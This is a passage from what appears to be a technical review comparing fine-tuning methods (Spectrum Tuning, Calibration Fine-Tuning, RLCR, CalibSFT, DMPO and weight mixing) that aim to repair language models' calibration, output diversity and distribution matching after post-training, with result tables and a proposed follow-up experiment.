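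Llama is an exception on calibration. Its instruction-tuned version had a lower ECE than its base model on four of the five tasks, and a lower one than the Spectrum-Tuned model on two. But instruction tuning also raised its average divergence from the target distributions, from 0.090 to 0.150. A single sharpening of all its probabilities would be unlikely to help one measure and hurt the other. However, the calibration test shows the model earlier examples from the same task, while the distribution test gives it only a description, so instruction-tuned Llama may learn well from examples but do poorly without them.

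The improvement in both ECE and divergence is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the "right" answer in this ECE is the option a particular respondent chose, not a fact. If 70% of people choose option A and a model gives A a probability of 70%, the model matches the population and is also right 70% of the time at 70% confidence. Matching the proportions on such questions therefore makes a model calibrated automatically. Sorensen and colleagues also report that the retrained models score about the same as their base models on tests of general ability, and generally below the instruction-tuned ones, but these tests do not measure confidence.

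Their further experiments come closer to isolating a cause. The next table averages the three model families.

| Starting model | Further training | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Distinct valid answers, description only | Distinct valid answers, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Base | Spectrum Suite, 38,800 sequences | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
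| Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Suite, 38,800 sequences | 0.069 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Base | Spectrum Suite, 3,900 sequences | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 |
| Base | Single-answer tasks, 3,900 sequences | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 |

Starting from the instruction-tuned model matters because it already has the failures. Spectrum Tuning brought its divergence down to the same 0.069 and produced 87% of the gain in yield from a description. The method therefore repairs models that have already had ordinary post-training. These experiments include no ECE figures, so it is unknown whether calibration recovered as well.

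Training on tasks with a single right answer made the base model worse at matching distributions and cut its yield with three examples from 37.2 to 21.2. This training used plain cross-entropy, with no rewards or preferences, so the result supports the view that narrow data alone can cause repetition. But the same training also doubled the model's yield from a description. That increase was over 40% of the gain from an equal amount of distributional data, and it presumably came from learning to follow the description and format. Part of the improvement from distributional data is therefore a generally better fit to the task.

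Counting the loss only on the first output of each sequence gave a divergence of 0.067 and a yield of 37.9 from a description, so those gains don't require long runs of examples, which mainly help when the prompt contains examples. Even the models that began as base models used something from post-training, because the markers that separate descriptions, inputs and outputs started from representations copied from the instruction-tuned models. With random starting values instead, the yield was only 21.0.

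### Training on mathematical distributions

A narrower repair is a cleaner test of whether fixing one failure fixes others. Baldelli and colleagues took 12 post-trained models from four families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and trained them only to produce random numbers. Each of the 1,988 training prompts names a distribution and its parameters and asks for one number. The researchers call this Calibration Fine-Tuning, using "calibration" to mean distribution matching.

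They compared two versions. In the hard-target version, a program draws numbers from the distribution and the model trains on them as ordinary text. In the soft-target version, the model receives the correct probability of every possible next token:

target for a token = probability of all valid numbers that continue with it / probability of all valid numbers that fit the text so far

Suppose the valid numbers are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each character is a token. The first token should be 0 or 1 with equal probability. After "0.", the next token should be 1 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%. The soft-target version needs 189 updates, compared with 1,988 for the other version. Both versions leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

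Both versions also worked about equally well. On 12 families of distributions left out of training, the median model's Wasserstein-1 distance, relative to the target's width, fell by a factor of two to four. Some of those families resemble ones in the training data, but one has four separate peaks, and no training distribution has more than one peak inside its range. Rewording the prompt did not remove the gains.

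Baldelli and colleagues then tested requests with no stated distribution. They sampled 100 independent answers to each of 102 prompts for things such as a name, a city or a food. They also ran NoveltyBench and repeated the exam-writing test, in which the correct answers should fall evenly among A, B, C and D. The table shows results for four models before and after soft-target training.

| Model | Distinct answers | NoveltyBench utility | Distance from even exam positions |
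|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% → 49.1% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.284 → 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% → 40.1% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.284 → 0.315 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% → 18.8% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.066 → 0.187 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% → 73.0% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.166 → 0.061 |

The share of distinct answers rose for eight of the 12 models, usually by a factor of two to seven. It fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model, which had been the most varied before training. The training contained no cities or foods, so the gains transferred from numbers to words. This measure includes invalid answers, so it can rise while quality falls. GPT-OSS-20B gave about twice as many different answers, but its NoveltyBench utility, which takes quality into account, fell by over 40%.

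The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school arithmetic problems. Across five short ability tests, GPT-OSS-20B's combined score dropped from 0.463 to 0.332, but Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from working through a problem.

The experiment did not measure confidence in factual answers. Its ability tests included factual questions, but scored only whether the answers were right. The experiment therefore connects requested proportions with variety, but does not show whether either is connected to confidence.

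The soft-target version left the log loss on general text the same or lower for 11 of the 12 models. Baldelli and colleagues take this as evidence that it did more than flatten the models' probabilities. The argument is weak if post-training had made those probabilities too sharp, because flattening alone could then lower the loss. For example, when a word follows 70% of the time, moving a model's probability from 93% to 82% lowers the average loss from 0.85 to 0.65. Their temperature test is more convincing. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the untrained model beat both trained versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. If the only problem were a uniform sharpening of the token probabilities, a suitable temperature should have fixed it.

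### Undoing post-training

Temperature flattens each token separately, which can turn a long answer into nonsense. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, flatten the probabilities of whole answers instead. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model contains two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards text the starting model finds likely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

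J(q) = average reward + α × H(q) − β × H(q, p)

Here q is the trained model, p is the starting model, H(q) is the entropy of q, and H(q, p) is −Σ q ln p. If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise, the optimum is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Setting α to three times β takes the cube root of every answer's probability, so it would exactly reverse the effect of cubing those probabilities.

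Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them. With both weights at 0.1, the preferred answer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this only to 99.9%, while raising it to 1 gives 80%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that answer. In practice, Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best, because quality suffered when α was large.

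They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model and reported more varied text, a wider range of viewpoints and better-calibrated answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. If sharpening causes both failures, a single setting should improve variety and calibration together, as it did here. But when an answer is one token, flattening the probability distribution reduces overconfidence mathematically, whatever caused it. Flattening also can't restore the original ranking of the options where post-training has changed it, as happened with the digits in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

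Another way to reverse post-training is to mix a model's weights with those of its base model. Jang and colleagues did this but measured only how well the model produced requested proportions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) used the same method in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* and measured confidence, variety and predictions of human answers.

On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, instruction tuning raised the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell slightly. Mixing in some of the base model recovered much of the lost calibration. Undoing only 10% of the change from instruction tuning lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks from 0.198 to 0.074, with about the same accuracy. Mixtures of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B also offered a better balance of variety and quality on NoveltyBench.

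Mixing the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models appears to repair three failures at once, but the failures need not share a cause. On SimBench, which scores how well a model predicts the distribution of people's answers, the base model scored 7.7, the instruction-tuned model 18.2 and the best mixture 20.4. If lost calibration were the reason for poor predictions, the well-calibrated base model should have scored higher than the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain as a benefit of restored calibration. Their mixtures were also more accurate than both original models in several tests. On MMLU-Pro, the best mixtures for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models scored more than 4 points above the instruction-tuned versions. Mixing weights evidently combines the strengths of the two models, which can improve many measures at once.

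### Rewarding accurate confidence

The opposite test is to repair confidence first. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes an answer and then a confidence c. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is surely wrong in order to state its confidence accurately.

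Based on the same formula, this reward seems unlikely to restore variety. Suppose a model has three candidate answers with 60%, 30% and 10% chances of being correct. If it states those chances as its confidence, the answers earn average rewards of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so training still favours giving the first answer every time. Stated confidence could then become accurate while agreement among repeated answers approached 100%, which would make confidence estimated from that agreement less accurate.

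Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a different kind of repetition, in the confidence levels the models stated. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated levels clustered on a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

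Their explanation is that a model can learn only from the figures it tries. In a simplified model, the push that training gives to a confidence value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and ū is the current average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 98% of its replies and 30% in the rest. The correct figure earns a much higher reward, but its push is only 0.008. If the model wrote the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. Sinha and colleagues' analysis of collapse among answers rests on the same multiplication by an output's own probability. Repetition of figures and repetition of answers may therefore persist for similar reasons, although a model can have either without the other.

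Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They draw 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the share of replies that are right and that reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They sample equally from all target values so that the training data includes enough low targets for the model to learn from. The model learns confidence from every reply but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

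The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning that the training did not cover.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
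| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Adding CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination for four other methods that reward accurate confidence. But on general reasoning, CalibSFT alone improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, and worsened discrimination, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. If a repair can improve one property of a model's stated confidences and worsen another, we can't assume it will carry over to other failures.

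Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improved calibration when they estimated confidence from token probabilities or from agreement among answers. This is some evidence that repairing what a model writes about its answers can also repair the answers' own probabilities. However, CalibSFT also trains the model on correct reasoning, which changes the answers directly. The study did not test output variety or requested proportions. It did not test self-assessment either, because the model gave its confidence after answering.

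*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the clustering by rewarding varied confidence figures. One reward is higher when the figures spread over the whole range, and another is higher when few other replies in the set repeat the same figure. A model could earn the second by writing 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 at random, so these rewards help only when combined with a reward for accuracy.

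### Training for varied solutions

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to write several candidate answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. On medical diagnosis and programming tasks, adding a reward for accurate confidence made the confidences for the whole set of answers much better calibrated. But on a hard version of HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, confidence in the top answer was less well calibrated than after training to give a single answer. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to make its confidences add up to 100%. The right answer was among the candidates for under 30% of these questions, so the total should usually have been far lower. Training for a wider range of answers can therefore create a new form of overconfidence.

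Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, train for varied reasoning without asking for confidence. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning settles on the first successful approach it finds. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each a target share:

target share of attempt i = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

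where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. With α at 1, attempts that earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 get targets of about 34%, 30%, 22% and 14%. The method computes the model's own shares from the average log probability per token and penalizes the squared differences. It adds this penalty to the usual training for higher reward, which works against the failed attempt.

The main test used optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, that have many valid solutions but few good ones. The score compares each solution with a standard solver's and is zero for invalid solutions. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

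These results show that the solutions were better, but not whether they were more varied. A model that always proposes the same excellent route would score higher than one that proposes five different good routes. Li and colleagues also found that DMPO had lower entropy than ordinary training, which they interpret as confident execution of structured reasoning. That may be right, but without a count of distinct solutions, the experiment can't establish that DMPO fixed repetition, let alone that the fix carried over to confidence.

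### The missing measurements

The next table lists what each experiment measured.

| Repair | Confidence in factual answers | Output diversity | Proportions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calibration Fine-Tuning | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft Preference Learning | Answer likelihood | Yes | Range of viewpoints only | No |
| Mixing weights | Answer likelihood | Yes | Predictions of human answers | No |
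| RLCR and CalibSFT | Mainly stated confidence | No | No | No |
| Several answers per reply | Stated confidence | Within one reply | No | No |
| DMPO | No | Only through solution quality | No | No |

Calibration Fine-Tuning would be the best basis for a fuller test, because its training data contain no facts and no statements about ability. An experimenter could measure answer likelihood, stated confidence and decisions about which tasks to accept in the same models before and after training. Control models would train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but the answer would always be the single most likely number. If sharpening links the failures, Calibration Fine-Tuning should improve the calibration of answer likelihood more than the control training does, and have little effect on stated confidence or task decisions.
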